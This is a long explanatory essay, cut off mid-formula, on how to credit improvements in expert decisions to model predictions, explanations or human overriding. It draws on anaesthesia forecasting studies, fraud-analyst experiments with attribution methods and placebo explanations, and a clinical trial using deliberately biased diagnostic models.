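# Whether explanations and human oversight, rather than the model's accuracy, make experts' decisions better

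## What a better decision can be credited to

In many lines of work, a person now makes decisions with the help of a computer program's predictions. Hospital software estimates the chance that a patient will get worse, and a payment company's software scores a purchase for fraud. These programs use a model, which is a formula fitted to past cases that turns the facts of a new case into a prediction. The doctor or analyst reads the prediction and then uses their own judgment, so they may not do what the model recommended.

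People who build and buy these systems usually want an accurate model, an explanation of why it gave its answer, and human oversight, which in practice mostly means that the expert can overrule the model. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) describe humans complementing the machine as a central promise of keeping a human in the loop. But experts normally get the prediction, the explanation and the power to overrule the model all at once. If their decisions then improve, the model's accuracy score does not show which of these caused the improvement.

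### An explained forecast in the operating theatre

*Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018) left this question open. It introduced Prescience, a system that forecasts hypoxaemia (low blood oxygen, defined here as a saturation of 92% or lower). The researchers trained and tested it on the records of 53,126 procedures at two hospitals.

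Prescience shows the anaesthetist a risk figure and a breakdown of it. In one sample display, the odds of hypoxaemia in the next five minutes are 2.4 times the usual level. The breakdown attributes a factor of 1.9 to a high body mass index, 1.4 to shallow breaths, 0.75 to a normal pulse and 1.2 to everything else, which multiply to 2.4. The breakdown is a feature attribution, which measures how far each input pushed the prediction up or down. It is also a post-hoc explanation, because a separate method produces it after training without simplifying the model.

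The method behind the breakdown uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing credit within a group. Write f(S) for the model's output when it knows only the features in a set S. With M features in all, feature i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves i out. In words, this is the average change in the output when feature i becomes known, over all the orders in which the features could become known. Take an invented patient for whom the model gives a 10% risk when it knows nothing, 16% when it knows only the body mass index, 14% when it knows only the shallow breathing and 24% when it knows both. Body mass index adds 6 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its share is 8. Shallow breathing adds 4 or 8, so its share is 6, and the shares sum to the 14 points between 10% and 24%. Prescience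 does this on the logarithm of the odds, which is why its factors multiply. Nothing in the procedure looks at the patient's physiology. It describes the model.

SHAP, the best-known software family for such values, is now the dominant explanation method in anaesthesia research, according to Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*. A rival method, LIME, computes attributions by fitting a simple model that approximates the complicated one near a single case. Explanations can also be if-then rules, similar past cases or counterfactual cases (a similar case for which the model gives the opposite answer), as Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) note in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, which overlays colour on the parts that most influenced the prediction.

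To test whether Prescience helped, Lundberg and colleagues replayed recorded surgeries on a web page to five practising anaesthetists. Each made 198 forecasts at the start of procedures, about whether the patient's oxygen would fall at any point, and 523 during procedures, about whether it would fall in the next five minutes. For about half of the cases they saw only the ordinary patient data, and for the rest they also saw the risk figure and its breakdown. Two groups of anaesthetists saw the risk figure for opposite halves of the cases, so nobody judged the same case twice.

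The anaesthetists estimated a relative risk, such as 3.4 times normal, and the researchers scored the estimates by the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that the anaesthetists gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen case in which oxygen fell than to a randomly chosen case in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Forecast | Anaesthetists without Prescience | Anaesthetists with the explained prediction | Prescience alone |
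|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| During surgery, next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The improvement is large and unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001 on both tasks), but it was measured in only five people, who worked at a screen with no patient to treat. The mix of cases was also far from ordinary. Hypoxaemia occurred in about half of the pre-surgery cases and a third of the others, and for the forecasts during surgery the researchers kept only clear-cut drops and clear-cut non-drops. They nonetheless extrapolated that if American anaesthetists now anticipate 15% of hypoxaemic events, Prescience might raise that to 30%, which would mean anticipating about 2.4 million more events a year.

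The University of Washington reported that the anaesthetists whom the developers consulted wanted a breakdown of the reasons behind each prediction. Its announcement, *Prescience interpretable machine learning system for predicting complications during surgery* (2018), quotes a claim that being told why the system is concerned "enables the doctor to make better treatment decisions." The experiment cannot support that claim. An anaesthetist who had entered Prescience's risk figure as the answer, without looking at the breakdown, would have scored 0.83 on the pre-surgery cases, well above the 0.76 that the assisted anaesthetists reached. Even partial copying would be enough to produce the entire gain. The breakdown may have helped people see when to copy the figure, or it may equally have led them to dispute forecasts they should have accepted. The study could not distinguish these possibilities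 because it had no group that saw the figure without the breakdown. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) make the same criticism in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, where they find the evidence for the system as a whole compelling and the evidence for the explanations nonexistent.

The results are more informative about overruling. Anaesthetists using Prescience did worse than Prescience alone by 0.07 before surgery and 0.03 during it. Lundberg and colleagues inferred that when an anaesthetist moved the estimate away from the model's, the change was more likely to be wrong than right.

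*Intraoperative prediction of postanaesthesia care unit hypotension* (Palla, Hyland and colleagues, 2022), a later study also from the University of Washington, made the same comparison. Nine anaesthetists forecast low blood pressure in the recovery room for 192 patients, first alone and then with a risk score and its top five contributing factors. Their AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.74; the model alone reached 0.82. Interviews gave some hint about the factors. One anaesthetist who disagreed with a score said that the list of factors "still did not get me closer to confidence one way or the other". But the study could not measure what the factors added, because again nobody saw the score without them.

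Palla and colleagues also show why AUC is an incomplete measure of accuracy. It measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, but a decision needs a threshold. Their model's AUC is 0.82 whichever threshold is used. Of 44 patients a day in their recovery rooms, about six develop low blood pressure. At one threshold, the model raises about 11 alarms a day, of which about four are correct, and misses two patients. Its precision (the share of alarms that are right) is then 33%, its sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) 62% and its specificity (the share of other patients for whom it raises no alarm) 84%. A lower threshold raises sensitivity to 79% but produces three false alarms for every correct one.

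A randomised trial at a hospital in St. Louis then tested a similar package during live surgery. Clinicians in a remote monitoring room rated each patient's risk of death and of acute kidney injury, with or without a display of machine-learning predictions. *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement* (Fritz, King and colleagues, 2022) describes a display that gave the predicted probability, the most influential features and their Shapley values. It was compared with no display because that was closer to current practice. *Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024) reports that, across 5,071 patients and 89 clinicians, ratings made with the display agreed more closely with the models but were not significantly more accurate. The AUC for death was 0.793 with the display and 0.780 without it,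 and the AUC for kidney injury was 0.734 with it and 0.688 without it.

The planners had chosen their sample size on the assumption that clinicians with the display would do about as well as the published models, but the clinicians did worse. In tests on earlier patients, the retrained models had reached 0.91 for death and 0.90 for kidney injury. The gap between those scores and the clinicians' somewhat overstates the clinicians' shortfall, since the patients differed and the clinicians could choose among only five grades of risk. Because the trial tested the display as a whole, its disappointing result is as hard to interpret as Prescience's encouraging one. It could mean that a distracting explanation offset a useful prediction, or that clinicians mostly ignored the prediction.

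### Three arms and a benchmark

Telling the sources apart takes three groups of experts, or three conditions through which the same experts pass. In the unaided arm they decide without any AI output. In the prediction-only arm they see the model's prediction or score and no explanation. In the explained arm they see the same prediction with an explanation. Researchers also need a model-alone benchmark, the result if someone carried out the model's output with no human decision. Three differences follow:

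- prediction effect = prediction-only arm − unaided arm
- explanation effect = explained arm − prediction-only arm
- oversight effect = expert with AI − model-alone benchmark

The oversight effect comes from overrides, which are final decisions that differ from the model's recommendation. It can be computed for the prediction-only arm or the explained arm, and the two figures will generally differ. The benchmark needs no extra participants if the researchers know the truth about every case. In court cases, they often do not, because they cannot observe whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have been safe to release (the problem of selective labels).

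Lundberg and colleagues had an unaided arm, an arm that saw predictions with explanations, and the benchmark, but no arm that saw predictions alone. They therefore measured only the combined effect of prediction and explanation, which before surgery was a 0.16 increase in AUC. Any split between the two is compatible with the data, including one in which the explanation effect is negative.

This difference can be negative. Guo and colleagues, who define the behavioural value of an explanation as this difference under random assignment, reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether beer reviews were favourable, and an explanation that gave reasons for both possible answers lowered their accuracy by about 2 percentage points. In the other, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that LIME picked out raised accuracy by 10 points over no explanation,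 but highlighting random words raised it by 7, so LIME's choice of words added only about 3 points. Some experiments therefore include a placebo explanation, which looks real but carries no information about the prediction.

The same paper gives a short proof that an explanation cannot add information about a case beyond the case's features and the model's prediction, because a program computes the explanation from those two. An ideal reasoner who already had both would gain nothing from it. If the expert sees every input the model sees, an ideal reasoner in the expert's place would gain nothing from the prediction either. In that case, any benefit experts get from the prediction or the explanation must come from help in using data they already had but overlooked or weighed badly. All experts have such limits, so explanations may still help, but the size of the effect depends on the people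 and the task, and only an experiment with people can measure it.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) reports one of the earlier experiments with all three arms. It had 300 participants, recruited online, with 50 assigned to each combination of arm and dataset. Participants used either US census data to guess whether a person had a high income, or data from COMPAS, a scoring system for criminal defendants, to guess whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. Everyone judged 50 cases, with the answers balanced so that guessing would score 50%. The explanation was an "anchor", an if-then rule that fixes the model's prediction regardless of the other features.

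On the census cases, where the model was right about 84% of the time, people did better with the prediction than without it. Adding the rule made no significant difference (p = 0.28). On the COMPAS cases, the three arms did not differ. The model was right about 69% of the time and unaided people 64%, so a prediction had little to add. Of the 200 people who saw a prediction, 14 were more accurate than the model. Ten of them were in the COMPAS group without explanations and three were in the COMPAS group with explanations. The researchers had expected the reverse, but these numbers are too small to mean much.

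Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the prediction-only arm, the census result would have encouraged the "reasonable but flawed inference" that explanations improve decisions. Their experiment does not rule out a small effect of explanations. Individual scores in a comparable group varied by about nine points, so with 50 people per arm the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of two or three points. The participants were also lay people doing an unfamiliar task. Amarasinghe and colleagues ask that experiments include the right arms and also take their task, data, participants and measure of success from the place where the system will run.

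### The arithmetic of following and overruling

Suppose each case has one right answer, and let *a* be the model's accuracy. Let *r* be the chance that the expert's final decision is right when the model is right, and *s* the same chance when the model is wrong. Then

team accuracy = *a·r* + (1 − *a*)·*s*.

An expert who always follows the model has *r* = 1 and *s* = 0, so their accuracy is *a*. Overruling the model lowers accuracy by *a*·(1 − *r*), the share of cases where the expert rejects a correct recommendation, and raises it by (1 − *a*)·*s*, the share where the expert corrects a wrong one. The expert is more accurate than the model only if (1 − *a*)·*s* exceeds *a*·(1 − *r*). This gets harder as models improve, because there are more correct recommendations to reject by mistake and fewer wrong ones to correct.

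Here is an example with invented figures. Experts on their own are right in 70% of cases, and the model in 85%. Per thousand cases:

| | *r* | *s* | Good recommendations kept | Bad recommendations corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided arm | – | – | – | – | 70% |
| Prediction-only arm | 0.91 | 0.18 | 773.5 of 850 | 27 of 150 | 80.05% |
| Explained arm | 0.92 | 0.20 | 782 of 850 | 30 of 150 | 81.2% |
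| Model-alone benchmark | 1 | 0 | 850 of 850 | 0 of 150 | 85% |

A trial with only the unaided and explained arms would correctly show that explainable AI raised accuracy by 11.2 points, but 10.05 of those points are the prediction effect and only 1.15 are the explanation effect. Experts with the full package are still 3.8 points less accurate than the model, because they corrected 30 of its bad recommendations but wrongly changed 68 good ones. To match the model, they would have to keep about 96.5% of its good recommendations if they still caught 20% of its errors (*s* = 0.20), or catch about 45% of its errors if they still kept 92% of its good recommendations (*r* = 0.92).

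Of the 1.15 points, 0.85 come from experts leaving good recommendations alone and only 0.30 from catching errors. An explanation could produce the 0.85 just by being persuasive, without helping experts judge whether a recommendation is right. Schoeffer and colleagues make the general point in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that if people follow or override without regard to whether the model is right, following more often still raises expected accuracy. In the notation above, someone who follows a fixed share *f* of recommendations on a yes-or-no question has *r* = *f* and *s* = 1 − *f*. With an 85% model, moving *f* from 0.8 to 0.9 raises accuracy from 71% to 78%. Schoeffer and colleagues also find that two interventions can produce the same gain, one by increasing adherence and the other by reducing it.

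We can therefore learn little about the quality of people's decisions just from how often they follow the model. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which the model is right in two-thirds of cases and people follow it in two-thirds of cases. Their decisions are 100% accurate if they override only its errors, and 33.3% accurate if they override only correct recommendations.

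*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. It calls reliance appropriate when people can tell the two kinds of advice apart and act accordingly. These terms fit *s* and *r*, except that when expert and model make the same mistake, the final decision looks like over-reliance even if the expert ignored the model. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts over-reliance only when a person abandons an initially correct answer for the model's wrong one, and notes that reliance cannot be inferred when the initial decision and the advice agree. Applying this definition requires asking people for their own answer beforehand, as Palla and colleagues did. They suspected that committing to a number first makes people tend to stick to it.

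Researchers can also use experts' initial answers to calculate how well the best possible combination of human and model judgements would perform. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares this ceiling with the performance of the human alone and the AI alone. If the ceiling is barely above the model's own accuracy, the expert knows little that could improve on the model's answers, and no explanation will make the expert's overrides raise accuracy by much.

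### Why the credit may not divide

The three effects don't sum to the total improvement because they don't all have the same starting point. In the invented example, the prediction effect is 10.05 points, the explanation effect is 1.15 and the oversight effect is −3.8. These sum to 7.4, but the improvement was 11.2. The prediction and explanation effects start from the unaided expert and do sum to 11.2, while the oversight effect starts from the model. The improvement can also be broken down using the model: putting it in the expert's place gains 15 points, letting the expert overrule it loses 4.95, and adding the explanation regains 1.15, which again makes 11.2. Someone deciding whether to buy the system will care about the first breakdown, and someone deciding whether to automate the decision will care about the second.

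An explanation can change a decision only if the expert is free to overrule the model. If experts had to follow the model, both arms with AI would score 85% and the explanation would have no effect, whatever it said. So no part of the improvement can be credited to the explanation alone.

Model quality enters too. If an explanation changes *r* by Δ*r* and *s* by Δ*s*, then

explanation effect = *a*·Δ*r* + (1 − *a*)·Δ*s*.

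A persuasive explanation could make experts keep more of the good recommendations (*r* rises from 0.90 to 0.95) and catch fewer of the bad ones (*s* falls from 0.30 to 0.20). These figures are again invented, and unaided accuracy is still 70%.

| | Model right in 85% of cases | Model right in 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Model-alone benchmark | 85% | 60% |
| Prediction-only arm | 81% | 66% |
| Explained arm | 83.75% | 65% |

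The explanation adds 2.75 points with the better model and subtracts 1 with the worse one, and its effect changes sign at an accuracy of two thirds. Overruling the model shows the opposite pattern in the prediction-only arm, subtracting 4 points with the better model and adding 6 with the worse one. The table makes the worse model's explanation look slightly better than it should, because it holds *r* and *s* fixed across models. Real experts might notice that a model is poor and discount it, or they might find its explanations as convincing as a good model's and correct even less.

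A trial that uses one good model measures the effect of explanations only for that model, and the result may not hold at another hospital or after the data drift. Testing whether it holds requires a factorial design, an experiment that varies two or more things at once in all their combinations. Experts would use a sound model and a faulty one, each with and without explanations, and would be free to overrule them. Researchers would also calculate how well each model performs alone.

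## Fraud analysts: one experiment run twice

Two experiments with professional fraud analysts included a condition that the anaesthesia studies lacked, in which people saw the model's prediction without an explanation. They also included a condition without the model's help and several with explanations. Both experiments used the same three analysts, retailer and model, yet the analysts became less accurate when they saw the model's score in one experiment and more accurate in the other.

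The retailer is a large online shop that the researchers do not name. Its fraud model is a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees to score every purchase from 0 to 1,000. The shop's system automatically approves purchases that score below 500 (about 82% of them) and declines those above 617 (about 3%). Human analysts review the purchases in between, plus some that the retailer's own rules pick out. They look at the addresses, the items, the buyer's device and location, and the card's history. In most of their cases, the model's score does not clearly separate fraud from a legitimate purchase, so human judgment has a fair chance of helping.

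### Three explanations for one score

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested three post-hoc methods on this task. All three produce feature attributions but calculate them differently.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a weighted sum to the fraud model's scores for altered copies of the purchase (5,000 here), counting the copies most like the original most heavily. The weights in the sum are the attributions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which gives each feature its Shapley value. The experiments used TreeSHAP, a version for tree models. TreeInterpreter, a free software package, splits a prediction into a baseline plus one contribution per feature. It follows the purchase down each tree and credits each change in the expected score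 to the feature the tree checks at that step.

TreeInterpreter therefore uses only one ordering of the features. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) criticise this approach as inconsistent. In an invented example, a tree scores a purchase 80 if the card is new and the shipping address differs from the billing address, and 0 otherwise. If each condition holds independently for half of all purchases, the average score is 20. When a purchase meets both conditions and the tree checks the card first, the expected score rises from 20 to 40 and then to 80, so the card gets 20 points of credit and the address gets 40. A tree that checked the address first would score every purchase the same, but the address would get 20 points and the card 40. SHAP averages the credits over both orders, so each feature gets 30.

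The analysts saw the six features that contributed most to the score, described in plain words. Features that raised the score were in red, and those that lowered it were in green. The layout was the same for every method, but the features listed often differed. On average, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their listed features, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%. LIME used just 34 of the model's 111 features, and one of them appeared in about 90% of its explanations.

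### The 2021 experiment

Jesus and colleagues ran the experiment in three stages. The analysts first saw only the purchase data, then the data with the model's score, and finally the data, the score and an explanation. The researchers chose the purchases so that about half were fraudulent, and the analysts had to accept or decline each one. Recall (another name for sensitivity) is the share of frauds that the analysts declined, and the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate purchases they declined.

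| Condition | Purchases | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| With SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

At face value, showing analysts the model's score lowered their accuracy by 11 points, and adding explanations raised it by 5.5 to 8.7 points. Analysts with the score alone did barely better than chance, and explanations seem to have recovered most of the lost accuracy.

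The statistical tests support less than this. Jesus and colleagues set the threshold for significance at p < 0.10, looser than the usual 0.05. By that standard, the score lowered accuracy (p = 0.08) and saved time (p < 0.01), and analysts were also faster with each kind of explanation than with the data alone. No kind of explanation produced accuracy significantly different from that with either the score alone or the data alone. The paper's summary still lists the accuracy gain from explanations as a highlight. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described that gain as statistically significant, although the 2021 paper states that it was not. The researchers had planned the explanation stage to detect differences of 15 points, so it could easily have missed a real gain of half that size.

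Part of the score's apparent harm also comes from the larger share of fraud in the sample that analysts reviewed with it. The reported percentages fit only one plausible set of counts, in which analysts with data only caught 33 of 92 frauds and declined 17 of 108 legitimate purchases. With the score, they caught 26 of 104 frauds and declined 18 of 92 legitimate purchases. Because they approved about three quarters of purchases in both conditions, they would make more mistakes in the sample with more fraud. If both samples had been exactly half fraudulent, the same recall and false-positive rates would have given accuracies of 60.1% and 52.7%, a gap of 7 points instead of 11.

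### The 2022 experiment

Amarasinghe and colleagues, including several of the original researchers, reran the experiment in conditions closer to the analysts' real work. They posted the results in 2022 and published them at the AAAI conference in 2024. They kept the true fraud rate among reviewed purchases, 15%, and used 500 purchases per condition. They also let analysts escalate a purchase to a senior colleague, as they can at work. They added one condition in which the explanation listed features picked at random, and another in which it listed irrelevant facts, such as whether the amount contained a 4, each with a random colour.

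The researchers also replaced accuracy as the main outcome. Their measure, Percent Dollar Regret (PDR), is the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a percentage of the revenue that perfect decisions would bring:

PDR = (losses from declined legitimate orders + losses from approved frauds) / possible revenue.

For an order worth *v* dollars, the terms are as follows:

- A legitimate order is worth 4*v*, made up of the sale itself and expected later purchases worth three times as much.
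- Declining a legitimate order loses 0.8*v*. The customer has a 50% chance of abandoning the sale, which costs 0.5*v*, and a 10% chance of never returning, which costs 0.1 × 3*v*.
- Approving a fraud loses 3*v*, because the shop refunds the cardholder, loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud.

Suppose an analyst reviews twenty orders of $100 each, of which three are fraudulent. The possible revenue is 17 × $400 = $6,800. An analyst who catches all three frauds but declines three legitimate orders loses $240, a PDR of 3.5%. An analyst who approves everything loses $900, a PDR of 13.2%. Both analysts are right about 17 of the 20 orders, an accuracy of 85%.

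| Condition | PDR | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate | Escalated | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 s |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 s |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 57.7 s |
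| Random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 s |
| Irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 s |

This time the score raised accuracy by 5.6 points (p = 0.03), cut escalations by 63% (p = 0.003) and saved 28 seconds per purchase (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference to PDR. Explanations made no significant difference to PDR, accuracy or escalations. Analysts took about 16 seconds longer with TreeSHAP (p = 0.01) and 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter (p = 0.03) than with the score alone.

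Most of the 28-second saving comes from an assumption. The researchers treated every escalated purchase as correctly decided and added ten minutes for the senior analyst's work. Cutting escalations from 5.9% to 2.2% therefore saves about 22 seconds per purchase. The analysts' own work got only about 6 seconds shorter.

The experiment could have missed a small effect of explanations on accuracy, because the margin of error on a difference is about five points either way with 500 purchases per condition. Recall, the share of frauds caught, is even less certain because each condition contained only about 75 frauds. The analysts caught about half of the frauds with the score alone and about 40% with each kind of explanation. That drop could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to suspect that explanations had a benefit the experiment missed.

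### What each change does to the conclusion

The fraud rate alone can reorder the 2021 results. Accuracy is a weighted average of recall and the share of legitimate purchases approved, and the fraud rate sets the weights. Applying the recall and false-positive rates from 2021 to different mixes of cases gives these accuracies:

| Condition (2021) | As reported | Exactly half fraudulent | 15% fraudulent |
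|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 60.1% | 77.0% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 52.7% | 72.1% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 58.5% | 80.5% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 56.4% | 78.1% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 59.5% | 79.5% |

Analysts who saw explanations declined fewer fraudulent purchases and fewer legitimate ones, which lowers accuracy when half the purchases are fraudulent and raises it when most are legitimate. At the real fraud rate, data only would no longer have ranked first, and the same decisions would have supported the conclusion that explanations beat unaided judgment. But the score alone would still have ranked last, so the arithmetic effect of the fraud rate cannot by itself explain why the score hurt in 2021 and helped in 2022.

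Switching from accuracy to PDR mainly changes the conclusion about the score. In 2022 the analysts caught about the same share of frauds with and without the score. Their extra accuracy came from declining fewer legitimate orders, a mistake that costs less than approving a fraud, so a gain of 5.6 points in accuracy became a gain of only 0.6 points in PDR. LIME had the best accuracy of the seven conditions and the worst PDR, although the differences in PDR could be due to chance. The researchers tried many other values for the costs in the formula and found no significant difference in PDR with any of them.

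Converting the 2021 results to PDR does not reconcile the experiments either. If all orders were worth the same and 15% were fraudulent, the 2021 rates would give a PDR of 11.6% with data only, 13.8% with the score and between 11.5% and 12.4% with explanations. The score would still appear to make decisions worse, and the explanations to reduce that harm.

The option to escalate let the researchers measure an outcome that the 2021 experiment could not, and the score had one of its clearest effects on escalation. It also made the results in the data-only condition look better, because analysts escalated most often there and each escalation counted as a correct decision.

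The remaining difference is in how the analysts behaved. With the score on screen, they caught 25% of frauds in 2021 and 49% in 2022. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that an unrealistic mix of cases may have misled them in 2021, since people who expect little fraud will approve too many purchases when half are fraudulent. That is plausible, but by 2022 the analysts had also done the task before, and the purchases were different. The researchers changed everything at once, so their data cannot show which change mattered. A factorial design would have varied the fraud rate and the option to escalate separately.

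Neither paper reports how the model alone performs on the purchases under review, so the effect of oversight is unknown. A crude substitute is to compare the analysts with a policy of approving every purchase, and whether human review then looks worthwhile depends on the measure. At a 15% fraud rate, the policy is 85% accurate, which is better than the analysts in any of the seven conditions. If fraudulent and legitimate orders were worth the same on average, its PDR would be about 13%, which is worse than the analysts' in any condition.

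### What a placebo arm rules out

If people decide better with an explanation than with the score alone, the information in the explanation may not be the cause. An extra panel on the screen might make them slow down and look again, or make the score seem more credible. A placebo explanation adds the panel without the information, so if real explanations improve decisions and placebos do not, the improvement must come from the information.

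Other experiments show that this precaution is needed. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) used the hotel-review task that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. People followed the model's predictions more often when they came with randomly highlighted words, though real highlighting had a larger effect. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019), 30 people used a prototype that recommended food, and empty justifications produced about as much trust as real ones.

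There was no improvement in the 2022 fraud experiment, but the placebos help explain the lost time. Excluding the ten-minute penalty for escalations, the analysts spent about 38 seconds on a purchase with the score alone, 42 to 49 seconds with real explanations and 49 to 53 seconds with placebos. Reading the panel seems to have slowed them down, whatever it contained.

Analysts felt surer with real explanations than with placebos, but their decisions were no better. They said they were sure of their decision 12% of the time with data only, 24% with the score, and between 27% and 36% with real explanations. With placebos, they were about as confident as with the score alone, and they rated the available information as worse than with data only, even though the same data were on the screen. So they could tell sensible explanations from nonsense. If the researchers had relied on the questionnaire,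 they would have declared the explanations a success. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues had already warned against judging explanations this way in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020).

The analysts recognised the placebos, so these conditions provide little evidence about fake explanations that look plausible. The analysts also saw the placebos last, after several hundred real explanations.

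### Three analysts and one firm

The researchers had only three analysts, so they randomly assigned purchases, rather than people, to conditions and took all three analysts through the stages in the same order. Any improvement with practice therefore favours the later stages. This makes the time saved by the score less certain in both experiments, but it makes the slowdown from explanations in 2022 more convincing, since the analysts had more practice by then and still took longer.

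The 2022 researchers also ran regressions that adjusted for each analyst's usual speed. The effects on time remained, so one analyst being slow throughout does not explain them. The regressions cannot show how a fourth analyst would react to an explanation, and interviews suggest that people react differently. One analyst stopped using explanations that made no sense and worked faster as a result, while another read each one carefully and checked it against the data. An average over the three analysts fairly describes this team, which included every analyst available for the job, but it is a weak guide to other teams.

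The setting also limits how far the result generalizes. An explanation of a middling score lists reasons that point both ways, and explanations might be more useful when the model is confident and wrong. The analysts got no feedback on their decisions, so they could not learn when an explanation deserved attention. They asked for things the experiment did not offer, such as a record of how reliable similar explanations had been and a screen arranged around the features that mattered.

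### The 2026 audit

A larger study has since addressed some of these weaknesses. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets covering card fraud, two kinds of credit, income and maternal health. Each participant went through the conditions, including a control with no explanation, in random order so that practice would not favour any one of them.

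The audit compared eight versions of Shapley values. A Shapley calculation needs the model's output when some features are unknown, but most models cannot run with missing values, so the software must fill them in. It can use zeros, averages, values from other cases or values from similar cases, and each choice can produce a different explanation of the same score. Every version showed participants the four largest contributions in the same layout, a bar chart with short written reasons.

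None of the eight versions significantly changed accuracy. Three clearly raised confidence, multiplying the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 1.5 to 1.6. Both findings agree with the 2022 experiment. The results on review time agree only partly. Six versions kept the typical time within about 6% of the control, but the version that filled blanks with zeros lengthened it by 16%.

The audit's accuracy estimates are imprecise, so the audit is better evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. For a person who is right in 80% of cases without an explanation, the margin of error for a typical version runs from about 74% to 86%.

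Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that explanations create a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically. Their data show that people became more confident without becoming more accurate, but the paper does not report whether explanations made people follow wrong scores more often. Participants were much less accurate when the model's score was further from the truth, but that would also happen if the same cases were hard for both the participants and the model.

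The audit is also not an independent check, because Sérgio Jesus and Pedro Bizarro worked on all three studies and staff of Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, took part in each. The company has no obvious interest in finding that explanations fail, but no team with different software and analysts has yet repeated the comparison.

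## Hospital doctors given sound and biased models

The fraud analysts always worked with the same model, so those experiments could not show whether explanations help people notice a bad model. Sarah Jabbour, David Fouhey and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this on hospital clinicians in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, published in *JAMA* in December 2023. Each clinician used a sound model for some patients and a deliberately biased one for others. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps as explanations.

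The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. This safeguard works only if clinicians distrust a prediction when they see bad reasoning behind it.

### The cases and the planted biases

The patients had acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot get enough oxygen into the blood. It has three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. A patient can have any combination of them, or none. For each patient, the clinicians reviewed the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They then judged how likely each cause was and chose treatments. The main outcome was diagnostic accuracy,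 the share of judgments about individual causes that matched the reference diagnosis.

The sound model scored each cause from 0 to 100. The biased model gave ordinary scores for two of the causes but followed a crude rule for the third. The trial's registration, copied on trials.co as *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, lists three versions of it:

- heart failure always scored high if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more
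- pneumonia always scored high if the patient was 80 or older
- COPD always scored high if the researchers had put the X-ray through a particular image filter

When a score was above 50, clinicians in the heat-map group saw an overlay made with Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method for neural networks that read images. Such a network turns an X-ray into a stack of coarse grids, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Write Aᵏ for grid number k and y for the model's score. Grad-CAM first works out how much the score would rise if the values in each grid rose, averaged over the grid, and calls this αₖ. The heat map is then

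map = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ),

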